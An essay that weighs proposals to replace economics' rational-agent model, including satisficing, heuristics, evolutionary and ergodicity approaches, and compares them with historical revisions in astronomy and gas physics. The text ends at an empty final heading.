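Optimising under the cost of thinking is harder than ordinary optimising. In the original model, the employee choosing a pension fund has to compare the funds. In the new one, she has to compare the possible ways of comparing them, which also takes thought. If that thought has a cost too, she should first decide how much of it to do, and so on without end. A theorist can stop the regress by assuming that she finds the best method at no cost, but this restores the unlimited reasoning power that the theory was meant to remove.

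The usual reply is that evolution or experience has left people with habits that suit their limits, so they behave as if they had worked out the best method, even though nobody does. A shopper who has wasted many afternoons comparing brands of soap learns to spend less time on it, without calculating what her time is worth.

This is the same argument as Friedman's billiard player, and trial and error has the same limits as market selection. Trial and error also needs feedback, and the new employee may not learn for thirty years whether she thought enough about her choice of pension fund.

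## The case for replacing the model

Herbert Simon avoided this regress by dropping the assumption that people look for the best option. In 1955 he described a person who decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard. He later called this satisficing, and it became a starting point for people who want to replace the rational-agent model.

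### Good enough, in the right surroundings

One of Simon's examples was selling a house. Suppose a seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000, and decides to accept the first offer of at least $270,000. Three offers in ten are that high, so she waits 3.3 weeks on average and sells for an average of $285,000. If each week of waiting costs her $1,000, she ends up with about $281,700.

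An economist who knew the range of offers would tell her to hold out for about $285,900, and she would net about that much on average after the cost of waiting. Her rough rule therefore costs her about $4,200. Under both approaches she takes the first offer above some figure, and they differ only in where that figure comes from. The economist calculates it from the range of offers and the cost of waiting, which the seller may not know. Simon's seller starts with a guess, lowers it if good offers are scarce and raises it if they come easily. If she never adjusted it, and the market fell until nobody offered more than $250,000, she would never sell.

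How well a simple rule works depends on the surroundings. In 1956 Simon imagined an animal that wanders at random until it sees food. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food and the animal can take 100 steps between meals. On an open plain, where each step brings 1,000 new places into view, the chance that it finds no food in that time is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In thick forest, where each step reveals only 100 new places, the chance is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. On the plain, the animal almost always finds food in time without ranking its meals, comparing routes or estimating probabilities.

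### How to catch a ball

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues turned Simon's idea into a research programme. They study heuristics, which are simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information, and ask which environments suit each one. They use the term "ecological rationality" for a good match between a heuristic and its environment.

Berg and Gigerenzer use the example of a baseball player catching a high ball, which resembles Friedman's billiard player. An as-if model would have the player work out where the ball will land from its speed, direction and spin and from the wind. Berg and Gigerenzer say that players instead use the gaze heuristic:

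1. Wait until the ball is high in the air.
2. Look at it and notice the angle of your gaze.
3. Run so that the angle stays roughly the same.

If the ball is at height h above the player's eyes and the angle of gaze is α, the ball's horizontal distance from the player is h / tan(α). At 45 degrees, a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away, and a ball 5 metres up is 5 metres away. If the player keeps the angle constant, the distance falls to zero as the height does, and the player meets the ball. Many other angles would work too.

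The two models imply different behaviour. A player who had calculated the ball's landing spot would run straight there and wait, and could point to it beforehand. Real players often back away and then run in, and even experts are bad at pointing to the spot. The models also lead to different advice, since a coach who believed the as-if model might put up a screen showing the wind speed.

This is strong evidence for a heuristic because it concerns the path players take as well as whether they catch the ball. But a player, unlike someone choosing a pension, has one clear goal and learns within seconds whether she has reached it.

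### The repair programme

Economists have mostly taken a different approach, which Berg and Gigerenzer call a repair program. Theorists began by assuming that people maximise expected money. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game that made this look absurd. In one version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so the expected prize is infinite. Yet few people would pay even $50 to play.

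Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, which he took to rise with the logarithm of wealth. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of the prize would value the St. Petersburg game, whose expected payout is infinite, at just $4. After Allais found choices that no utility function could explain, Kahneman and Tversky also replaced probabilities with decision weights.

| Theory | What people multiply and add | Problem it was meant to solve |
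|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Probability × money | How to value a gamble |
| Expected utility | Probability × utility | Bernoulli's coin game |
| Prospect theory | Decision weight × value of a gain or loss | Allais's choices, among others |

Berg and Gigerenzer object that theorists revised the model by changing the numbers people are assumed to multiply, without finding out whether people multiply and add at all. Each revision also assumed a harder calculation, even though the evidence for it was that people had not acted as if they had done the easier one.

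The usual formulas for weighting and adding also imply that enough of one good thing can make up for losing nearly all of another, which critics of the model find absurd. Some quantity of ice cream, for example, would compensate a person for hardly ever seeing her grandmother. House buyers, by contrast, often refuse to consider anything below a certain size, however cheap. This saves a lot of effort, since checking 20 houses against a minimum size takes 20 comparisons, while comparing every pair on 8 features takes 1,520 (8 × 20 × 19 / 2). A 1989 review of studies that traced how people decide found clear evidence of such cut-offs, but evidence of weighting and adding only where there were few options and features.

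A defender of the model can reply that its thin version allows cut-offs. Any consistent ranking of a finite list of houses fits some utility function, even if the buyer puts every small house at the bottom. Berg and Gigerenzer's objection therefore applies to the smooth formulas that economists normally use, and to the claim that these formulas describe how people think.

### Heuristics can be as-if models too

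If realism is the test, heuristics have to pass it as well. Gigerenzer and two colleagues proposed the priority heuristic in 2006 for choices between gambles. For gains, it works like this:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the highest prize on offer, choose the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst outcome. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the smaller chance.
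3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher top prize.
4. If the top prizes are equal, choose the gamble that gives the better chance of winning it.

In Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's problem, people first chose between 2,400 pounds for sure and a gamble with a top prize of 2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. The worst outcomes, 2,400 and 0, differ by far more than 250, a tenth of the top prize, so step 1 selects the sure thing. The second choice was between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400. Both gambles can pay nothing, and their chances of doing so differ by only one percentage point, so step 3 selects the gamble on 2,500. Most people made the same two choices.

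The heuristic also selects the sure $1 million in Allais's original problem, where prospect theory with its 1992 parameter values makes the wrong prediction. The heuristic's designers already knew about these choices, but Berg and Gigerenzer report that it also predicted the majority's choices among other gambles better than prospect theory did.

Moscati doubts that anyone thinks through the steps of the heuristic. Its designers say that when one gamble's expected value is at least twice the other's, people don't use the heuristic and simply choose the gamble with the higher expected value. To check this, people would have to multiply and add, which the heuristic was supposed to spare them. He also cites experiments in which people considered the outcomes between the worst and the best, which the heuristic says they ignore.

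For example, gamble X offers a 10% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of $60 and a 1% chance of $100. Gamble Y offers a 10% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of $40 and a 1% chance of $101. The expected values are $54.40 and $36.61, which are close enough for the heuristic to apply. The worst outcomes and their chances are the same, so the heuristic selects Y because its top prize is $1 larger, even though hardly anyone would choose that gamble.

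Moscati concludes that heuristic models are also as-if models, and he does not consider this a flaw. He regards the steps in all such models as stories that help theorists organise their thinking and predict choices, whether or not anything similar happens in people's heads. He also sees a trade-off, because heuristics simple enough for people to use tend to explain few of their choices.

Part of his case rests on introspection, which is poor evidence here because few ball players could describe the gaze heuristic, even though their movements fit it. But he is right that being a list of steps does not make a heuristic realistic. A heuristic's supporters need separate evidence that people follow the steps, as they have for ball players.

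### Does inconsistency cost people anything?

Berg and Gigerenzer challenge the rational-agent model as a standard for good decisions, citing a lack of evidence that inconsistency harms people. In experiments by Berg and two colleagues, people who violated expected utility theory earned more than those who obeyed it. In another of his studies, people with inconsistent beliefs about a prostate cancer test had more accurate beliefs than people who were perfectly consistent. This is possible because someone who reasons flawlessly from a false belief will be consistent but wrong.

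The result about earnings is weaker evidence. Someone who always takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 is consistent with the theory, yet earns $10 less per choice, on average, than someone who gambles. She may be content with that, so average earnings don't show whether people choose well by their own standards.

Some inconsistencies cost money. The popular answers to Kahneman and Tversky's pair of gambles, which Thaler cites, leave people $10 worse off than the unpopular ones, whichever outcome occurs. The Dutch evidence that more consistent people are wealthier also counts against Berg and Gigerenzer, although it is only a correlation. But Echenique and his colleagues found that most violations in household food shopping involved small sums. It seems that inconsistency can be expensive but often is not, so an economist who calls it a mistake should say how much it costs.

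### Collins's specification for a new model

In his Works in Progress essay, Collins focuses more on the lack of a theory to connect the biases than on any particular heuristic. He reports that behavioural scientists could not predict which of many interventions would raise vaccination rates, although laypeople could. He thinks a better model would focus on error instead of bias, assume only methods that a human mind can carry out, account for the environment in which each method is used, and draw on several disciplines.

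The difference between error and bias comes from statistics, where

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the average restaurant in a city deserves 60 points out of 100, and a diner reads one review of a restaurant that deserves 70. Reviews are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she takes the review's score as her estimate, the estimate has no bias and an average squared error of 10² = 100. If she moves the score 40% of the way towards 60, her estimate will average 66, which gives it a bias of 4 points, and its standard deviation will be 6. Its average squared error is then 4² + 6² = 52, about half that of the unbiased estimate.

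For a restaurant that deserves 90, the same adjustment gives a bias of 12 and an average squared error of 12² + 6² = 180, so her estimate would have been more accurate had she believed the review. A researcher who studied only exceptional restaurants would conclude that diners are irrational.

One of Collins's examples from evolutionary biology is the work of Sarah Brosnan and colleagues, who found that chimpanzees were reluctant to trade one food for another but showed no such reluctance with toys. This reluctance, known as the endowment effect, appeared with tools for reaching food only when the food was there. The researchers suggested that the effect evolved because exchanging valuable things was risky. The usual account of loss aversion gives economists no reason to expect a difference between food and toys.

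Evolutionary theory may also help economists identify people's objectives. A man who buys an expensive car instead of saving for retirement may be making a mistake, or he may be advertising his wealth to rivals and potential partners. If he is advertising his wealth, teaching him about compound interest won't help him.

From computer science, Collins takes temporal difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions. A chess program might estimate its chance of winning at 50% and then, a move later, at 70%. It treats the later figure as better informed and corrects the earlier one:

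new estimate = old estimate + α × (later estimate − old estimate).

With a learning rate α of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52% before the game ends. Neuroscientists later found that the brain chemical dopamine seems to carry a similar signal in people and animals. If good feelings come from doing better than expected, that might be why people judge outcomes against a reference point.

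This explanation is attractive, but it supports a correction that economists already have. Kőszegi and Rabin also made the reference point depend on expectations, by adding a term to ordinary utility. Here computer science would strengthen the case for the existing model rather than the case for replacing it.

Collins more or less accepts this at the end of his essay, where he defends the rational-actor model. He writes that evolution is "ruthlessly rational" and that computer scientists also try to make the best use of limited resources, so he expects a new theory to keep some features of the old one. He still objects that economists get people's objectives wrong, worry about bias instead of error and neglect the limits of the mind. Supporters of resource rationality would agree with most of that. Collins describes what a new theory should look like but does not claim to have one, so it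 is hard to say whether it would replace the current model.

### Kanazawa's case for evolutionary biology

Kanazawa wants economists to abandon the rational-agent model completely and start from evolutionary biology, which he considers more fundamental because genes and cells are smaller than people and firms. But by that argument, particle physics should replace biology. To explain why economics sometimes succeeds, Kanazawa points out that engineers design lifts and aeroplanes with Newton's mechanics, although relativity is more accurate. He thinks the rational-agent model works well enough for matters that were unimportant in human evolution, mostly those involving money. A defender who wants to forecast prices or tax revenue could readily accept that.

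Kanazawa's central idea is that the human brain has trouble with things that did not exist while it was evolving. When petrol becomes cheaper, for example, many drivers buy a better grade but do not spend the savings on better groceries. Economists find this odd because a dollar is worth the same wherever it was saved. Kanazawa replies that our ancestors had no money, and that a favour owed by one friend could not repay a debt to another. He also explains why people treat a chance of one in a billion as if it were far larger. A life of 70 years has 25,550 days, so our ancestors had no need to tell one in a million from one in a billion.

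These explanations may be right, but Kanazawa fitted them to biases that were already known. If people had turned out to be too patient, a theorist could have said that our ancestors had to store food for the winter. One of his explanations is that people and animals persist with failing projects because, in a world without prices, past effort was a useful guide to value. Yet some studies have found that young children and some animals do not do this. Kanazawa admits that the explanation may need to become more complicated if those findings hold up, although he criticises economists for making the same kind of repair.

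The proposal does make one prediction in advance. Kanazawa believes that general intelligence evolved to deal with unfamiliar problems, so more intelligent people should overcome their evolved habits more easily and show all the known biases less strongly. As evidence, he cites work by Keith Stanovich showing that more intelligent people make fewer reasoning errors, and a study of his own in which they behaved more selfishly in a one-off game, as standard game theory predicts.

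The evidence for Kanazawa's theory of intelligence is weaker than it looks. Stanovich's findings date from 1999 and 2002, before Kanazawa published the theory in 2004, and most other theories would also predict that clever people make fewer mistakes. Chapman and colleagues found more loss aversion among people with high cognitive ability, the opposite of what Kanazawa predicts. Eminent economists also often ignore their own advice, which Kanazawa concedes is a difficulty. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to calculate the best mix of investments, but split his retirement money equally between shares and bonds to avoid future regret.

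Psychologists had criticised the theory of intelligence well before Kanazawa applied it to economics. Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan argued in *Psychological Review* in 2006 that general intelligence describes differences between people, whereas an evolved adaptation is a trait that members of a species share.

### Ergodicity economics

One of Kanazawa's explanations is that evolution favours caution because descendants multiply from one generation to the next, so a single disastrous generation can undo many good ones. Reinvested money multiplies in the same way, and the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators have based a new theory of choice on this.

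Their standard example is a bet on a fair coin that increases a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. On average, each round multiplies her wealth by (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run she loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

Suppose many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds. Their average wealth should grow to about $13,150, but someone who gets 50 heads and 50 tails will end up with 52 cents. Only about 14% of the players will finish ahead. The average is high because a very small number become extremely rich.

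*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, 2014) calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time settles at its expected value. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, so its expected value is a bad guide to what will happen to any one player. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) proposes that people choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run. When wealth multiplies, this is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. In the coin game the logarithm changes by an average of (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) / 2 = −0.053 a round, so the player should refuse.

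Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives the same answer, but he used the logarithm to describe what money is worth to a person, while Peters and Adamou use it to describe how her wealth grows. If she instead won $50 or lost $40 each round whatever her wealth, her money would grow by about $5 a round in the long run, and she should accept the bet. Their theory therefore predicts that the same person will be cautious when each round multiplies her wealth and indifferent to risk when each round adds or subtracts a fixed amount. This is an advantage over theories in which economists have to estimate the utility function from people's choices.

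However, the theory does not explain everyday caution very well. Many people refuse an even bet to lose $100 or win $110. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth W refuses only if (W + 110) × (W − 100) is less than W², which means she has less than $1,100. When gains and losses are additive, the theory predicts that people always accept. Rabin's theorem is as much a problem for ergodicity economics as for any other theory that relies on a utility function of wealth.

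Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, say that Peters has misunderstood the theory he wants to replace. Expected utility applies to a one-time decision. It weights the possible outcomes by their probabilities and does not assume that the person will experience the average.

They also give an example in which choosing by growth rate leads to a terrible choice. A person starts with $10,000 and must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round, so she will certainly end up with less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 in each round with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^−200,000, which leaves her with practically nothing. B gives her a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million. Yet the growth rate, measured as the average power of ten by which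 her wealth is multiplied each round, is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so a person who wanted the highest growth rate would choose A.

Peters's supporters can answer that the growth rate matters in the long run, and that over 100,000 rounds B would almost certainly ruin her. But then the theory can't guide her choice over three rounds, and people make many of their most important decisions only a few times. The example is an equally strong objection to the view that utility must be logarithmic, but not to expected utility theory, which allows other utility functions. Doctor and colleagues add that people also care about what they can spend along the way, for instance while raising children.

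The main evidence for the new theory comes from an experiment by David Meder and colleagues, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019). In one session, each participant started with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of 50/50 gambles that added to or subtracted from their money. In another session, the gambles multiplied it. The utility functions that best fitted people's choices changed between the sessions, and people were more cautious when the gambles multiplied their money, as Peters had predicted.

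Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, offer a different explanation. The researchers paid out only ten of the 312 gambles, chosen at random at the end, so participants could not know how any single choice would affect their final payment. This effect was harder to judge when results multiplied, and people tend to be more cautious when the odds are unclear or the problem is complicated. The researchers' version of prospect theory also left out decision weights, so the study did not test that theory fairly.

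According to Peters and Adamou, there is robust experimental evidence that people's apparent utility functions change in this way. Such a change counts against the idea that each person has a fixed taste for risk, but observing it does not show why it occurs. A better test would make the multiplying gambles as easy to understand as the adding ones, or use people equally good at both.

### Doing without beliefs and desires

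Ergodicity economists still assume that people want more wealth, but the philosopher Paul Churchland argued in his 1981 paper "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" that the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is itself a theory, and probably a false one. He said it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how infants learn, has barely improved since the ancient Greeks, and does not connect with what neuroscientists have discovered about the brain. He expected a mature neuroscience to replace it, as modern chemistry replaced alchemy. If he is right, the rational-agent model would have to be replaced too, because its utilities and probabilities are numerical versions of desires and beliefs.

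Defenders usually reply that the everyday theory predicts behaviour extremely well. Jerry Fodor's example was a stranger who telephones from another city and arranges to meet someone at an airport the following Tuesday. From that agreement alone, the stranger can predict where the other person will be days later, which no neuroscientist could do from a description of her brain. Terence Horgan and James Woodward added in 1985 that the theory was never meant to explain sleep, and that it has in fact developed, since psychologists now use unconscious beliefs and desires to explain behaviour that puzzled earlier generations.

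Churchland could answer that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well for a long time. But the astronomers who gave it up had another theory that could predict the positions of the planets. Neuroscientists do not yet have a replacement that can predict everyday behaviour, such as who will be at the airport on Tuesday.

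## What happened to earlier theories that were patched

Astronomers eventually gave up Ptolemy's system, but the popular account of how this happened is mostly wrong. In that account, medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles to make the Earth-centred system fit new observations, until Copernicus replaced it in 1543 with something simpler and more accurate. Thomas Kuhn gave a version of this account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), writing that "astronomy's complexity was increasing far more rapidly than its accuracy". One edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* claimed that by the thirteenth century each planet needed forty to sixty epicycles.

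### Plain Ptolemy in 1500

Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, checked this story by using a computer to calculate daily planetary positions for three centuries from the Alfonsine Tables. Astronomers had used these tables since the thirteenth century to predict planetary positions. The tables gave each outer planet a single epicycle, and nearly all their numbers were Ptolemy's own. Gingerich's results agreed so closely with the predictions of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful forecaster of planetary positions around 1500, that Stoeffler must have used the same simple theory. If a better version with extra epicycles had existed, he would surely have used it.

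Copernicus did not reduce the number of circles either. He needed 18 to describe the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets in longitude (position along the zodiac), while Ptolemy needed 15. His predictions were not much better. Stoeffler's pre-Copernican positions for Mars were sometimes wrong by nearly 5 degrees, about ten times the width of the full Moon, and in 1625 the tables based on Copernicus were wrong by nearly as much. Gingerich adds in Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* that Copernicus knew the old tables had put Mars two degrees out in 1503, but never gave this as a reason for his new system.

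Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988), defends Kuhn. He points out that Kuhn wrote that astronomers adjusted Ptolemy's circles, not that they multiplied them, so counting circles does not refute him. Astronomers had also added a device to account for a supposed slow oscillation of the equinoxes. Some rejected epicycles and used nested spheres centred on the Earth. Girolamo Fracastoro needed 79 of them. Copernicus complained about this lack of an agreed method, and he may have seen that his own system had more potential for improvement, even if its first tables were no better.

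The last point is fair, because errors that were just as large after Copernicus do not show that astronomers were satisfied before him. The 79 spheres are weaker evidence, since Fracastoro published them in 1538, more than twenty years after Copernicus first sketched his system. Griffiths also concedes that Kuhn never identifies the astronomers who made all the adjustments, and that the history Kuhn relied on mostly describes failed attempts. Copernicus may well have been reacting to a real muddle, but it was not an accumulation of epicycles.

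### What Copernicus and Kepler gained

Copernicus could explain why planets appear to go backward. The Earth moves faster than Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and each of them seems to reverse as the Earth overtakes it. The Earth is then between the planet and the Sun, so the planet has to be opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy knew that the outer planets always reverse when they are opposite the Sun, but he had to build this into his model by making each one turn on its epicycle in step with the Sun.

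Copernicus also determined the relative sizes of the orbits. In Ptolemy's model, only the ratio of the epicycle to the deferent affects where a planet appears, so doubling both circles changes none of the predicted angles. Gardner points out in *Realism and Instrumentalism in Pre-Newtonian Astronomy* that Ptolemy left the distances of the five planets unspecified in the *Almagest*. He worked them out in a later book, but only by assuming there was no empty space between one planet's region and the next.

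If the Earth goes around the Sun, an outer planet's epicycle represents the Earth's orbit, so it must be the same size for all the outer planets. For Mercury and Venus, the deferent represents the Earth's orbit. Dividing a planet's other radius in Ptolemy's model by the one that represents the Earth's orbit therefore gives the planet's distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's distance.

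| Planet | Ptolemy's deferent | Ptolemy's epicycle | Distance from the Sun | Years per orbit, from Kepler's rule | Actual years per orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 60 | 22.5 | 0.375 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Venus | 60 | 43.2 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Mars | 60 | 39.5 | 1.52 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 60 | 11.5 | 5.22 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Saturn | 60 | 6.5 | 9.23 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The farther a planet is from the Sun, the slower it moves. In 1619, Johannes Kepler announced that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. The fifth column applies his rule to Ptolemy's numbers, which were nearly 1,500 years old by then. Ptolemy had no reason to look for such a rule, because his distances depended on a guess about empty space.

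*The case of early Copernicanism* (Crupi, 2023) lists nine facts that astronomers already knew and that follow from the basic Sun-centred layout together with other observations. Ptolemy could fit all nine, but only by choosing the details of his model to suit them. For example, in the Sun-centred layout, an outer planet appears to reverse when the Earth overtakes it. This happens once every P/(P − 1) years for a planet with a period of P years, which is every 2.14 years for Mars, 1.09 for Jupiter and 1.04 for Saturn. Saturn must therefore reverse most often of the three, as astronomers had already observed.

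Many historians hold that the early Copernicans were right by luck, because both systems could account for everything anyone had seen. Crupi thinks the nine facts gave them good reasons. But Tycho Brahe proposed a third system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Crupi treats it as a variant of Ptolemy's, which seems hasty, because Tycho's system fixes the same relative distances as Copernicus's and explains the reversals equally well. The nine facts are therefore good evidence that the planets go around the Sun, but much weaker evidence that the Earth does.

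The gain in accuracy came from Kepler. Working with Tycho's observations of Mars, he found that his best model with a circular orbit was still wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, or about an eighth of a degree. Tycho's measurements were better than that, so Kepler gave up circles. He proposed that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, at a distance

r = p / (1 + e × cos φ),

where φ is the angle from the planet's closest point to the Sun, p sets the size of the ellipse and e, the eccentricity, measures how far it departs from a circle. The planet speeds up near the Sun, so that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The small epicycles that Copernicus had kept were no longer needed. In 1631 Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun on the day Kepler had predicted.

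*The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* quotes the historian Otto Neugebauer, who thought that without Tycho and Kepler, Copernicus would only have prolonged Ptolemy's system in a slightly more complicated form. For more than sixty years, Copernicus's theory had the better foundation but used more circles than Ptolemy's and made equally bad predictions. An astronomer who judged the two systems by counting corrections or comparing errors would have had no reason to switch.

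### A correction that Clairaut withdrew

Isaac Newton explained Kepler's ellipses in 1687 with a force of gravity that weakens with the square of the distance, but the Moon's orbit was harder to explain. The orbit's farthest point from the Earth, called the apogee, moves around the Earth once in about nine years. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut, Leonhard Euler and Jean le Rond d'Alembert each calculated this motion from Newton's law and got eighteen years.

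In November 1747 Clairaut told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the law needed another term. In his version the force is proportional to

1/r² + k/r³,

where k is a constant length. A k of about 3,200 kilometres would roughly supply the missing motion. The extra pull would then be a little under 1% of the total at the distance of the Moon, and about 0.002% at the Earth's distance from the Sun, where nobody would notice it.

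According to *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann, 2010), Euler objected that the term would be too large for Mercury, which is much closer to the Sun. Calculation supports his objection, since with the same k, Mercury's orbit would turn by an extra 4 degrees a century. At the Earth's surface, the new term would make gravity 50% stronger than the value Newton's law gives from the Moon's motion, but Newton had found that measured gravity closely matched that value.

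According to IMCCE's *Une brève Histoire de la mécanique céleste* (2022), the naturalist Buffon objected on principle that Clairaut was adapting the law to a difficulty, and that a law with two terms describes two forces instead of one. Critics of behavioural economics mean something similar by an epicycle. But Buffon did none of the calculations, and a law of nature can have two terms.

Clairaut settled the matter by calculating further. To work out how the Sun disturbs the Moon, he had to know where the Moon was, which he was trying to find. So he assumed that the Moon moved on a slowly turning ellipse, calculated the disturbance, and got a slightly different orbit, in which the apogee moved forward by 1°30′ on each trip around the Earth. In 1748 he started again from this new orbit. The terms he had left out changed the Moon's distance by less than 1% each, yet the apogee now moved forward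 by 3°0′35″, which agreed with observation. He withdrew his change to the law on 17 May 1749.

For a pendulum released from 20 degrees, the second correction is less than a hundredth of the first. In Clairaut's calculation, the second correction added as much as the first, so he could not have known in advance how bad his first answer was. Euler, who had been reluctant to accept the result, wrote in 1751 that only this discovery allowed anyone to regard Newton's law as solidly established.

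### Neptune and Vulcan

Uranus caused the next difficulty. Astronomers had recorded it 17 times as a star before William Herschel discovered it in 1781, and no single orbit would fit both the old positions and the new ones. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of its motion, blamed the old observations, but soon new observations didn't fit his tables either. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes the other proposed explanations, which included a collision with a comet, a resisting medium in space, a massive moon and a law of gravity that changed far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier trusted Newton's law and looked for an unknown planet.

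Le Verrier first assumed that the unknown planet was 38 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, then calculated the orbit that would best account for the errors in Uranus's predicted position. By the end of August 1846 he had predicted a longitude of 325°58′. On 23 September Johann Gottfried Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched that part of the sky from Berlin with a new star chart. They found an object missing from the chart at 326°57′, about one degree from the prediction, and by the next night it had moved. Le Verrier's orbit was wrong, however, as Neptune turned out to be only about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

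Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. Under Newton's law, a single planet going around a perfectly round Sun would follow the same ellipse for ever. Mercury's ellipse slowly turns, and astronomers measure how far its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves each century. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, give these figures, in arcseconds (there are 3,600 in a degree):

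| Cause | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow turning of the Earth's axis, which shifts the observer's measurements | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| Other planets and the Sun's shape | 10.0 |
| Total | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Left over | 42.6 |

Le Verrier put the remainder at 38 arcseconds in 1859, and Simon Newcomb raised it to about 43 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, perhaps a planet, was responsible. Within months Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to him that he had seen such a planet cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited Lescarbault and worked out an orbit. Le Verrier defended the planet's existence for the rest of his life, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Why Everyone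 Went on a Wild Goose Chase*.

Sky at Night Magazine's *The search for Vulcan* notes that by the mid-1860s a British journal for amateurs was listing Vulcan as the innermost planet, although the planet had not appeared when predicted. Two experienced observers, James Watson and Louis Swift, reported seeing it during the eclipse of 1878. But Koberlein explains that further observations did not agree with theirs, and that some supposed sightings were stars that appeared near the Sun. Newcomb also considered a ring of dust or asteroids, but *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* points out that the ring would have disturbed Mercury and Venus in ways that astronomers did not observe.

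The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity. If the force falls with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, an orbit turns by about 0.104 arcseconds each time the planet goes around. Mercury makes 415 orbits a century, which gives the required 43 arcseconds. However, the extra turn per orbit is the same for orbits of any size. The Moon goes around the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its orbit would turn by an extra 139 arcseconds, and astronomers had measured the Moon's motion well enough to rule that out.

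Albert Einstein explained the remainder on 18 November 1915 with his new theory of gravity, the general theory of relativity. In that theory an orbit turns on each revolution by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century. Physicists and astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula for other purposes, so Einstein could not adjust any of them to improve the fit. When he had tried an earlier version of the theory on Mercury in 1913, he had got only 18 arcseconds, and he had to find a different theory.

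### Van der Waals and real gases

Not every flawed theory is either rescued intact or thrown out. The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a fixed quantity of gas, called a mole:

P × V = R × T,

where R is the same constant for all gases. The law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. In his doctoral thesis of 1873, Johannes Diderik van der Waals corrected both assumptions:

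(P + a/V²) × (V − b) = R × T.

The constant b allows for the space the molecules take up, and a allows for the attraction between them, which reduces the pressure on the walls. Each gas has its own a and b. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. The effects of both constants fade as the gas gets thinner.

For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 27°C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar. Van der Waals's equation, with the usual constants for carbon dioxide (a = 3.64 L² bar/mol² and b = 0.0427 L/mol), gives 22.4 bar, which is closer to the actual pressure of about 22 bar.

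The equation also had consequences that van der Waals had not built into it. It implies that a gas has a critical temperature, above which no amount of pressure will turn it into a liquid. It also implies that all gases should follow the same curve if pressure, volume and temperature are measured as multiples of their values at the critical point, and real gases come close to doing so. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used this rule to estimate how far he would have to cool helium, and liquefied it in 1908.

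But the equation is still wrong. When chemists set a and b from carbon dioxide's critical temperature and pressure, it puts the critical volume about 36% too high. Below the critical temperature it also has the pressure rising as the gas expands, which cannot happen, and James Clerk Maxwell had to add a separate rule in 1875 to remove that part of the curve. Later physicists derived a series of corrections from the forces between molecules,

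P × V / (R × T) = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …,

and van der Waals's constants give a rough value for the first coefficient, B = b − a/(R × T). Teachers still use his equation because it shows in a simple way why real gases differ from ideal ones, and engineers use more accurate descendants of it.

### What separated these cases

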